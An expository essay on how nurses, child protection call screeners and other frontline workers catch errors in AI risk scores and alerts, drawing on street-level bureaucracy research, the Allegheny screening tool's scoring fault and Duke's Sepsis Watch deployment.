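# Frontline workers as the unacknowledged safety check on deployed AI

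## Discretion, coping and the worker between the AI system and the public

Hospitals, police forces and welfare agencies use AI systems for tasks such as drafting text, rating reports of child neglect for risk, warning that a patient shows signs of infection, and matching a face on camera to a police photograph. An employee usually handles the output before it affects the person concerned. Nurses, officers and caseworkers notice things that never get into a database, and some use this knowledge to catch the system's mistakes. It is hard to say how much public safety depends on this, because job descriptions, budgets and safety files leave out much of this work.

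Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping out in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when the hospital's software flagged a newly arrived patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for a rapid dose of intravenous fluids. Hart examined the patient, an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, and he feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse, citing the alert, told him to give it anyway. He refused, and a physician who overheard the argument stepped in. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the physician ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid; Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that she received a slow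 infusion of fluids instead. Neither account shows that the flag was false, and the woman may well have had sepsis. The mistake was to respond to the flag with a standard treatment that was dangerous for her, and an AI system can do harm in this way even when its predictions are correct.

As far as the published accounts show, no rule required Hart to question the alert. He was carrying out an *informal check*, in which staff catch or correct AI errors although no rule, role or record requires it. A *formal check* belongs to a role and comes with time, authority and a record. The hospital could have created one for the same error by assigning one nurse on each shift to look for kidney failure in every flagged patient before any fluids were given, with time to do it, the power to stop the order, and a log of the result. This would not necessarily have been a better check, since a nurse who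 is bored and filling in a form may notice less than one who is worried about the patient. But it would still have taken place on Hart's day off, whereas informal checks tend to be *person-dependent*, meaning that they work only as long as particular individuals are present, skilled and willing.

### Why the rules leave room and the budget does not

The idea that such people shape what an institution actually does is much older than AI. Its standard statement comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers, who deal with citizens directly and have wide *discretion*, the room to choose among courses of action in a case. (Frontline worker is the broader term, and takes in a nurse at a private hospital.)

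Lipsky thought that better rules mostly could not remove this discretion. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to a set format, and no police officer could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. The public also makes contradictory demands of these workers. It expects them to be impartial but compassionate about special circumstances, and to give uniform sentences that also fit the offender. Adding rules can even increase discretion. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's day were so extensive and changed so often that workers could follow only the most basic ones and had to choose among the rest. Lipsky also thought discretion persists because it supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

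*Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) compares how a person and a trained classifier handle a case unlike any before it. The person can notice that the case is strange and rethink what the rule is for before deciding. The classifier applies the boundary fixed by its training data, perhaps with great confidence, and can change only after someone corrects the result. The paper's example is Facebook's ban on nudity. Once the company exempted breastfeeding, human moderators had to debate and decide whether a picture counted if the baby was not feeding. An algorithm trained on earlier pictures removed some of these pictures. The argument fits risk scores and alerts better than recent language models, which can take an unusual circumstance into account before they answer, provided that somebody has typed it in. Neither kind of system can account for a catheter that is visible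 at the bedside but missing from the record.

The rules leave room for judgment, but workers have little time to exercise it. Lipsky describes legal services lawyers who were responsible for 80 to 100 clients but actively working for about a dozen, and a court in which 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. He argues that adding staff would help less than one might think, because demand grows to meet supply. He compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew more drivers until congestion returned. New caseworkers pick up inactive files, so more clients get some service, but the time per client hardly changes. If he is right, an agency that buys an AI system to free its staff for careful work should not assume that the careful work will follow, because the time saved may well go to the next case in the queue.

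Workers who cannot do the job as described invent shortcuts, and Lipsky's best-known claim is that these routines and devices "effectively become the public policies they carry out". His example is the US Veterans Administration, whose hospitals for a time could not treat outpatients unless they were waiting for admission. Doctors treated outpatients anyway and listed them as awaiting a bed. This was a *workaround*, an unofficial practice that gets the job done despite a fault or gap in a system, and it was in effect the policy for their patients. When the agency allowed outpatient care, the number of patients listed as awaiting a bed at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 within five months.

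Workarounds can also be unjust. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule to integrate its projects racially by offering applicants places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Employees who wanted to protect the elderly white tenants they had traditionally favoured coached some applicants on how to qualify as emergencies and mislaid the files of others, and the plan failed. These clerks used the same freedom that Hart used to protect a patient, so anyone who relies on frontline discretion as a safeguard has to accept the risk that workers will use it to preserve segregation or other injustices.

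### Towards, away from and against the client

Public administration calls these adjustments *coping*. Scholars used the word in different ways until *Coping During Public Service Delivery* (Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues, 2015) reviewed and organised the literature from 1981 to 2014. *Street-level bureaucrats help clients, even in difficult circumstances* (Tummers, 2015), a policy brief on the same project, defines coping as what workers do, when dealing with clients, to master, tolerate or reduce the demands and conflicts they face every day. This excludes private cynicism and talking to a spouse about work, because clients encounter neither directly. The remaining behaviour falls into three families: moving towards clients, away from them and against them.

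In a benefits office where a program scores each claim for fraud risk, a caseworker might have a high score on the screen and thirty claims still to process.

She moves *towards* the client if she opens the file, checks the payslips by hand and finds that the program has counted one employer twice. She copes by giving up her own time, probably her lunch break. Tummers describes a real case of this among workers who helped Americans sign up for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The enrolment technology kept failing. Staff who had expected a routine service job found themselves working eighteen-hour days as all-purpose caseworkers, and some quit. Their labour was *repair work*, the human effort that makes a system function in a workplace it has disrupted.

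A worker moves away from the client if she accepts the score because checking it would take twenty minutes. This is usually called rationing, and it need not be malicious. It is almost invisible from the outside, because the file for an accepted score looks the same whether or not she thought about it.

She moves *against* the client if she could reopen the claim but tells the claimant that the computer has decided and there is nothing to discuss. Tummers classifies rigid rule-following as moving against clients, and using the computer's decision as an excuse is the modern form of it.

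Tummers breaks down the published record by profession, as shares of the coping behaviour that the studies described:

| Profession | Towards clients | Away from clients | Against clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare professionals | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| Teachers | 69% | 26% | 6% |
| Social workers | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Police officers | 37% | 22% | 41% |

These figures reflect what researchers chose to write about, so they are weak evidence of how an officer or a nurse spends the day. Still, the large contrast between nursing and policing suggests that a check depending on the worker wanting to help the person affected is likely to be weaker in jobs whose purpose is to impose sanctions.

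The typology sorts behaviour by whom it serves, not by whether it is correct, and this limit matters for AI. A caseworker who approves a fraudulent claim out of sympathy also moves towards the client. The typology also doesn't explain why one office checks and another does not. *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), a newer review of 165 studies, links most coping behaviour to organisational and environmental factors, and finds no association between most of it and personal factors. An informal check may well depend on one conscientious nurse, but whether she keeps it up probably has more to do with her ward than with her character. The review also adds a fourth family to the typology, moving *with* clients, in which workers deliberately involve them in the service.

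In *Street-level bureaucrats' cognitive coping during public service delivery*, Edri-Peer and Cohen (2026) reviewed 129 studies and found that workers' ways of coping range from empathy to emotional detachment and "othering". A worker who no longer sees claimants as individuals has little reason to check whether a score fits each one.

### From the street to the screen to the system

Lipsky doubted that society would "abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines and programmed formats". Two decades later, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described agencies that had largely done so, tracing the change through student grants and speeding fines.

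Dutch grant officials once knew their applicants. They telephoned students to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the income of parents who ran shops and kept poor accounts. They could also award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials could do little but accept or reject what the computer proposed. The law still held them responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms, software calculated the award, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a *screen-level* bureaucracy. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, no clerks type in forms. Applicants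 enter their own data, agencies exchange records, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it, or answer complaints.

Police officers in the Netherlands used to stop speeding drivers and might give only a warning. If a driver could show convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing, the prosecutor could reduce the fine. From 1990 the country moved these offences into administrative law, with cameras and fixed penalties. This removed the prosecutor's check, because the law no longer permitted a reduction for a missing sign and the agency had no one equipped to consider one.

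Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose when expert systems fully supported them, and software does not apply an official's personal prejudices. But they worry that discretion has moved to system designers, who now decide what a vague term in a statute means. For example, designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm that an administrative court later refused to accept. A designer's misreading affects every applicant, while a clerk's prejudice affects only the cases that clerk handles. If no employee handles individual cases, the first person in a position to notice the error is the applicant who receives the decision.

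Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules, and left open whether it applied to teaching, nursing and policing. The literature review *Digital discretion* concluded that the scope of street-level work is shrinking as digital bureaucrats operate computers in its place. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI moves discretion between levels of an institution, reducing it in routine tasks and preserving or even enlarging it in complex ones. Their paper is mainly conceptual, but it describes Hart's position better. He could still use his own judgment, but because of the hospital's alert and protocol, doing so meant defying a supervisor.

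### Watching the machine and taking the blame

A worker assigned to monitor an AI system may still fail to check its output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention to warnings after many have proved false or useless. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), describes a slower effect, drawing on aviation research. Pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and their skills decay when a machine does the flying, so they are out of practice when the automation fails and they must take over. A caseworker who has not assessed a claim unaided for five years may be in a similar position, though the aviation evidence does not prove it.

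People can also rely on a system too little. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use a program's output, often after seeing it make a mistake, even when the output is more accurate than the person's own judgment. An *override*, a worker's decision to depart from the system's recommendation, may therefore correct an error or introduce one. Only the outcome can show which, so an override alone is not proof of a good check.

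When things go wrong, the worker at the screen is also the easiest person to blame. Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure over which they had little control, while the technology's reputation stays intact. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that they should have left running, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level, and the plant's managers had put off known repairs. Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misclassified the woman, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's system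 was driving. When Elish wrote, the safety driver was the one facing possible criminal charges.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, but the technicians who ran it largely escaped blame. They had no way to see that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the software before the public heard of it. Elish expects crumple zones most after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which the operator could see trouble and the machine was working as designed. Much of the AI used in public services fits that description. A risk score can work as its makers intended and still be wrong about a particular family, with a caseworker's name on the decision.

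Workers can feel exposed whether they follow an AI system's alert or override it. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis in California, received a sepsis alert about a patient and doubted it. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports her saying that she would have needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, and the test came back negative. The hospital replied that such protocols are recommendations, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but a nurse who believes she could be disciplined will draw the blood whether or not she is right about the rule. Some laws now require that a worker be named as the human overseer, which could improve or worsen her position depending on whether she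 is also given authority.

### Four questions for each case

None of these works offers a way to compare one frontline check with another. The following four questions are a device for doing so, made for the six cases that come next and borrowed from no published framework:

1. What error do staff catch?
2. Is the check part of anyone's job?
3. How many people can do it?
4. Would anyone notice if it stopped?

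In Hart's case, the error was a standard treatment ordered for a patient it could have harmed. Examining her was plainly his job, but his supervisor did not think that refusing the order that followed from the alert was. Any experienced nurse who saw the catheter could have drawn the same conclusion, but fewer would have held out against a direct instruction, and the outcome also depended on a doctor being within earshot. If Hart had complied and the woman's lungs had filled, her chart would have shown a very sick patient who received the recommended care on time. The *Nurses* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, does list the episode, but under a date in February 2026, years after the event, and the entry relies on Hart having told the story.

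## Child protection hotlines: call screeners who corrected faulty risk scores

Hart's story concerns one patient and rests largely on his own account, but the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, provides evidence from thousands of decisions. For about two and a half years, a software fault there showed wrong risk scores to the staff who decide which families the county will investigate. The staff did not know about the fault. Researchers later obtained both the scores that staff saw and the correct scores, so they could test how far staff had simply followed the scores they were shown.

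### From the call to the score

When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener spends an average of 25 to 35 minutes taking the details and writing them up. If the allegation meets Pennsylvania's legal definition of abuse, the county must investigate. Most reports allege neglect instead, and for these the screener recommends either "screening in" the report, which opens an investigation, or screening it out. A supervisor reviews the recommendation.

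The screener can search a county database for the children and adults in the report. It links their child welfare, criminal justice, public benefit and behavioural health records, which contain hundreds of items, too many to weigh systematically during a shift. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these items into one number. The screener sees the number only after entering the details of the report.

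*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the original version of the tool. For each child, one statistical model estimated the chance of a placement outside the home, and another estimated the chance of a new report. The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could still recommend against an investigation with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated only 66 percent of the reports with this label.

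The county still uses the tool in a changed form. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that the score now reflects only the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years of the start of an investigation. When the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" message instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and only a supervisor can approve a different decision. Since October 2019, a "Low Risk Protocol" message has recommended no investigation when the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven, and a screener can depart from it without special approval. For all other reports, the screener sees the number and there is no default. Screeners and supervisors have discretion in all three situations,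 according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a summary by the county's Department of Human Services. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, also says staff use the score alongside their experience.

### Family history that came back as zero

The original tool calculated its scores in real time, and some of its database queries wrongly returned zero. The model could therefore score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the problem was fixed in February 2019.

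*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a methodology report from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, includes a worked example that helps show what the fault could do. An older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for a repeat report, and a younger sibling scores 7 and 11. The screener sees the highest of the four scores, 15. Suppose, as the county's example does not, that the fault produced these scores because the query returned zero earlier reports when the family had four. With the right inputs, the older child's placement score would have been 18, and the screener would have seen that score with a mandatory label. Instead she sees 15 with no label, and no sign on the screen that anything is missing. She can still find the four reports by opening the family's file in the database.

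Accounts differ somewhat on how common the faulty scores were. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that most of the scores on screen were equal or very close to the correct ones, whereas Cheng and Chouldechova found that screeners were more likely to see an underestimate than a correct score. The average error was small. For the most experienced staff, the mean score was 13.5 on screen and 14.6 when correctly calculated. But even a small error could matter if it lowered a child's placement score below 18.

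### What staff did with the wrong numbers

De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 on which staff had discretion. The tool clearly influenced staff, who chose to investigate more high-scoring reports and fewer low-scoring ones after its introduction. The county investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after, probably because it investigates as many as its resources allow.

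Staff relied on more than the score on screen, because they treated reports with similar displayed scores differently depending on whether the score was right. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those the tool had scored too low and around 30 percent of the others. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same proportion whatever the screen showed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

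Staff did much less to correct scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the reports that carried the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all reports that carried it. Below the top of the scale, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct scores of the same size. After controlling for the type of allegation and other features of the case, Cheng and Chouldechova estimated that, compared with a correct score of the same size, a score that was too low made an investigation about 12 percentage points more likely, while one that was too high made it only about four points less likely. They suggest that staff may prefer an unnecessary investigation to missing a child at risk. That preference is understandable, but the check did little for families whose scores were wrongly high, and a visit from child protection can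 be frightening and intrusive.

A "correct" score here is only what the model would have produced with the right inputs, and it could still be wrong about the family. Investigators' later decisions provide a partial test. Among investigated reports that had shown scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those the tool had underestimated and for 15 percent of the rest. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that investigators do not see the score, so they were not copying it, although the same family history may have influenced them too.

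Screeners may have compensated for the faulty scores without realising that any were wrong. This explanation fits the data at least as well as the idea that they spotted the errors. They had heard the call and could read the original records, which still contained the missing history, so they could have formed their own view and given the score limited weight. Cheng and Chouldechova's estimates support this explanation. Among experienced staff, an extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of investigation by only 0.8 percentage points when the features of the case were held constant. This would also explain how the fault lasted until 2019 even though staff repeatedly compensated for it.

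The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the zeros. They also think it might have made things worse, because staff who trusted the display could have stopped opening the records.

Discussions among caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, where a similar tool was on trial, suggest that staff outside Pittsburgh also work this way. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman and three co-authors, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of these discussions. Caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When a score conflicted with their own judgment, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. They did not object to the tool in principle. These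 habits protect a team well against faulty scores but also make it likely to explain away correct ones.

### Eleven veterans and forty-nine temporary staff

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience mattered. Many of the screeners had learned to read the raw records before there was a score, and the researchers asked whether people hired later would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this question using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed the 76 screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, junior if they started after it arrived and handled at least 300, and temporary otherwise.

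| Group | Screeners | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 11 | 40.7% |
| Junior | 16 | 34.1% |
| Temporary | 49 | 25.2% |

Junior staff followed the score more closely than senior staff. Each extra point raised the chance that junior staff would investigate by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior staff. Between the lowest score, 1, and the highest, 20, the chance rose by roughly 21 percentage points for junior staff and 15 for senior staff. Senior staff investigated more often at every score. The researchers could not rule out that supervisors gave senior staff the more worrying cases, and they made no claim about which group decided better.

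Senior, junior and temporary staff seemed to respond to the faulty scores in almost the same way. When a report had no mandatory label and its score was too low, senior staff were 13.8 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the score was correct. The increase was 14.8 points for junior staff and 14.0 for temporary staff. The study found no evidence that experience improved the ability to compensate, either in these cases or in the smaller set of mandatory ones.

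These results give some support to the idea that the check depends on who is screening. Eleven people handled two-fifths of the reports, and they were the ones with practice at deciding without a score. If they had all left, the office would have relied on colleagues who gave the score more weight. Such a loss is plausible because turnover in child welfare is high.

There is no sign that temporary staff were worse at correcting faulty scores than veterans, as we would expect if the check had depended on the veterans' particular skill. The ability to compensate seems to have come mainly from things everyone in the office had: the caller on the line, access to the records, half an hour, and a supervisor who would read the recommendation. This makes the check sturdier than Hart's, which needed somebody willing to defy an instruction.

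The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few points between the groups. They are also group averages, so they could hide one or two people who never opened a file. And the newer staff worked alongside the veterans throughout, so nobody has observed this office staffed only by people who learned the job with a score in front of them.

Colleagues may have mattered because formal training was only a three-hour session before the launch, covering how the model worked and how well it predicted. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami et al., 2022), based on interviews with workers at the agency and observations of them, found that much of their reliance on the score depended on their own beliefs about what it could and couldn't do, which they largely had to work out for themselves. A new screener can learn the tool's quirks only by trial and error or from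 someone who already knows them.

This evidence comes from an office between 2016 and 2019, using a model that the county has since replaced. The high-risk default may also have become stronger. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that, under the replacement model, staff became substantially more likely to investigate children who fell under the high-risk protocol. Investigators also became eight percentage points less likely to open a case for the children in investigated neglect reports, though other policy changes may account for part of this. If staff now override the default less often, the override rates from the period of the fault overstate how often they do so today.

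### Who reduced the racial gap?

About 13 percent of the county's residents are Black, but around half of the reports involve a Black child. Two groups of researchers have studied whether the tool makes this inequality worse, and their main conclusions sound contradictory. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that workers had reduced a disparity in the algorithm, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the algorithm had reduced a disparity in workers' decisions.

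Cheng's team compared the decisions staff made with the tool's help to those the tool would have made alone. After the county sent them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the new figures for the share of children the county investigated, or would have investigated.

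| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The bottom row is hypothetical. The county did not design the tool to decide alone, and under this rule the county would have had to investigate many more children of both races. The rerun also reversed the original result on accuracy, with the tool alone going from 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it to 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate, but the rerun still supported the finding on disparity.

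Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared staff decisions before and after the tool's introduction, across 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child and no Black children. That gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the tool arrived. Among reports with similar scores and circumstances, the gap was 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1. The gap in how often courts removed children from home within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points, though this estimate is less certain.

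Both conclusions can hold because one uses the tool alone as its baseline and the other uses the staff alone. The details also suggest how the tool and the staff could each have acted as a check on the other. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated high-scoring reports about Black children more often than equally high-scoring reports about white children. The default to investigate raised both rates, but the rate for white children had more room to rise. In the highest-scoring group, the racial gap fell by 6 percentage points, or 65 percent. At lower scores, where no default applied, staff could still decline to investigate many of the families that a purely automatic rule would have investigated.

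The evidence in favor of the tool is respectable but not decisive. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool under contract to the county, and they disclose an interest in a data analytics company. Their year-by-year results show that the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened again. The reduction lasted only among high-scoring reports. The simple before-and-after comparison in the table, which covers fewer years and counts children instead of reports, shows hardly any change.

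### What a randomised trial adds

Unlike these studies, the experiment in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) could show whether children were safer. It ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and used a tool from the same family, which scored a child's risk of removal on a scale of 1 to 20. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned households, with 4,681 children in all, so that teams could see the scores for only some families. Using the tool was voluntary, and no score made an investigation mandatory. Teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they had access to it.

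Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records from across the state. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the team could see (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injury were 21 percent lower (p = 0.068). These results are encouraging but not overwhelming. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not the formula for combining them, and the injury result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

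Seeing the score helped the teams choose better which children to investigate, though it is unclear how. When the teams had seen a score, the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm, and investigators found more injuries among the children they selected. They did not achieve this by obeying the score, since they investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without it and did not shift their investigations towards high-scoring children.

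The most likely explanation is that the tool summarised the family's past but contained nothing about the new allegation. The teams' notes suggest that, with the history already condensed, they paid more attention to what had changed. Mentions of timing, such as whether a problem was new or urgent, rose by 4.3 percentage points, and mentions of siblings or custody rose by 4.1. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The length of discussions did not change significantly, and teams seem to have used the same time to consider better questions, whereas Lipsky would have expected any time saved to go to further cases. The evidence from the notes is only suggestive, since it relies on counting words.

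Grimon and Mills also simulated a county in which the tool alone selected the riskiest 30 percent of children for investigation. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, children did no better than they had when staff used it, though the difference was too small to be sure of. Relying on the tool alone would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without it. Making investigations compulsory for top scores, as Allegheny County does by default, would probably have added little, because teams who saw the scores were already identifying most of the high-scoring children who were in danger. This is hard to reconcile with Rittenhouse and colleagues, who credit the default with much of the improvement in Allegheny County. A screener working alone may need stronger prompting to investigate than a team of five, but neither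 study tested that.

The Colorado trial shows that staff can add information that a model lacks. It cannot show that they would have caught a fault, because the scores were working properly.

### The check at the hotline

In Allegheny County, some risk scores were too low because the calculation left out part of a family's history. Staff compensated for these errors but were much less effective at correcting scores that were too high.

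Correcting faulty scores was partly the screeners' job. They were responsible for deciding what to do with each report, and a supervisor reviewed the decision, but nobody had the task of checking scores. The county expected screeners to read the linked records, though Rittenhouse and colleagues report that it gave little guidance on how to use them and, in the years before the tool, had no way to confirm that a screener had looked. The habit of reading those records, which compensated for the faulty scores, was therefore an informal check that screeners made as part of their formal role.

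All three groups of screeners, including temporary staff, compensated for the faulty risk scores to a similar degree, at least while experienced colleagues were around.

If screeners had stopped correcting the scores, probably no one would have noticed. The county would probably have gone on investigating about 45 percent of reports, because its resources determined how many it could investigate. Screeners do not normally learn what happened to the families they screened out, except in rare cases where a child died or nearly died. Researchers could detect the corrections only because the fault made the displayed scores differ from the correct ones. Now that the two match, a screener who reads the records will often make the same decision as one who merely trusts the score, so the difference between them may not be visible until another fault occurs.

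## Hospital alerts: the nurses who make warnings usable or set them aside

Screeners in Allegheny County saw a family's risk score while they were deciding about that family. But hospital warning systems run all day on every patient's record, and each alert reaches somebody who is busy with something else. That person has to work out whether the patient is really in danger, and then persuade others to act or hold back.

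### A score, a threshold and a tablet

Sepsis has no single test and no agreed definition, and experts who review the same cases often disagree about which patients had it. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina first tried to detect it with a pop-up in the electronic health record. For some patients the pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86 percent of the warnings. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe Sepsis Watch, the system their team built next, which the emergency department began using in November 2018.

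Suppose a man arrives with a bad cough. Every five minutes the software copies new data from his record, such as his pulse, test results and medication, and checks whether he already meets the hospital's definition of sepsis. Every hour a neural network combines these data with his age and medical history to estimate the chance that he will meet it within four hours. If he meets the definition now, a black card with his details appears on a tablet. If his estimated risk is above 60 percent, the card is red. A nurse on the rapid response team, which attends to patients anywhere in the hospital who suddenly get worse, carries the tablet. She phones the emergency physician in charge of the man's care, who decides whether to treat him for sepsis. If the physician decides to treat him, the nurse uses the tablet to follow up the steps that federal regulators expect within three and six hours, such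 as blood cultures and antibiotics.

At the 60 percent threshold, only about one high-risk alert in five was correct. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more patients. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, explain that the team also considered staffing when it set the threshold, and estimated that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. The actual load was much lighter: on an average day, about 14 patients met the definition and about seven were at high risk.

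The model produces scores without explanations. The team accepted this because the treatment for sepsis is much the same whatever the cause, and the clinicians leading the project cared more about accuracy than explanations. But a nurse who called a physician about a red card could not say why the card was red.

### What the nurses added

Under the original instructions, the nurse was supposed to watch the tablet and call about every black or red card. Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", studied how the nurses did this in practice, and she and Elizabeth Anne Watkins published the results as *Repairing Innovation* (2020). According to a summary by Data & Society, the research institute that issued it, the report argues that a new AI system breaks existing working relationships and that somebody has to mend them before the system can work. At Duke the response nurses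 did most of this repair work, which Elish and Watkins say institutions often overlook and undervalue.

These nurses and the emergency physicians had rarely dealt with each other before, and their relationship needed the most repair. Now a nurse was phoning a senior doctor she might never have met about a patient only the doctor had examined. Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, writes that this reversed the usual hierarchy and caused tension at first. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the physicians in early 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. One nurse recalled physicians asking whether the calls had something to do with a lawsuit. The physicians feared a malpractice claim if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

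The nurses worked out for themselves how to make the calls go well. They began reading the patient's full record before calling, a step the designers had not thought of. They could then mention the patient's cough and the tests already under way, which showed that this was not a cold call. They grouped patients from the same part of the department into one conversation and avoided ringing just before a shift change. Many opened by asking how the physician was, or whether it was a good time, to find out how busy the physician was. According to Elish's later conversation with two members of the Duke team, also published by Data & Society, the nurses also used what they knew of the team's schedules. Even so, a doctor in the middle of a resuscitation might be out of reach for an hour or two.

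The nurses were careful about rank. One told Sandhu and colleagues that she did not argue with a physician who was not worried about sepsis, because the physician knew the patient while she was looking at a screen. Another thought that doctors who did not know her would react badly if she pressed for antibiotics, and that it would be different if she worked alongside them.

Most of this work was meant to get physicians to listen, and only some of it could catch the model's mistakes. A nurse might find an innocent explanation for a red card in the record, but under the original rules the nurse still had to call. The physician, who could see the patient, then set the false alarm aside. The nurse brought the alert to the right doctor at a moment when the doctor could think about it, with enough background to judge it. Staff had cancelled most of the earlier pop-ups, and the physicians said that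 a human voice got their attention in a way that pop-ups did not.

The physicians were even less enthusiastic than the nurses. One complained that every call disrupted the department's work and that the calls often contained nothing new. Another had noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to trigger a call about an hour later. This is plausible, since the model's inputs include tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect an infection. In such cases, the nurse was in effect calling to report the physician's own suspicion. The same physicians had also seen false alarms for lung disease, and at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call.

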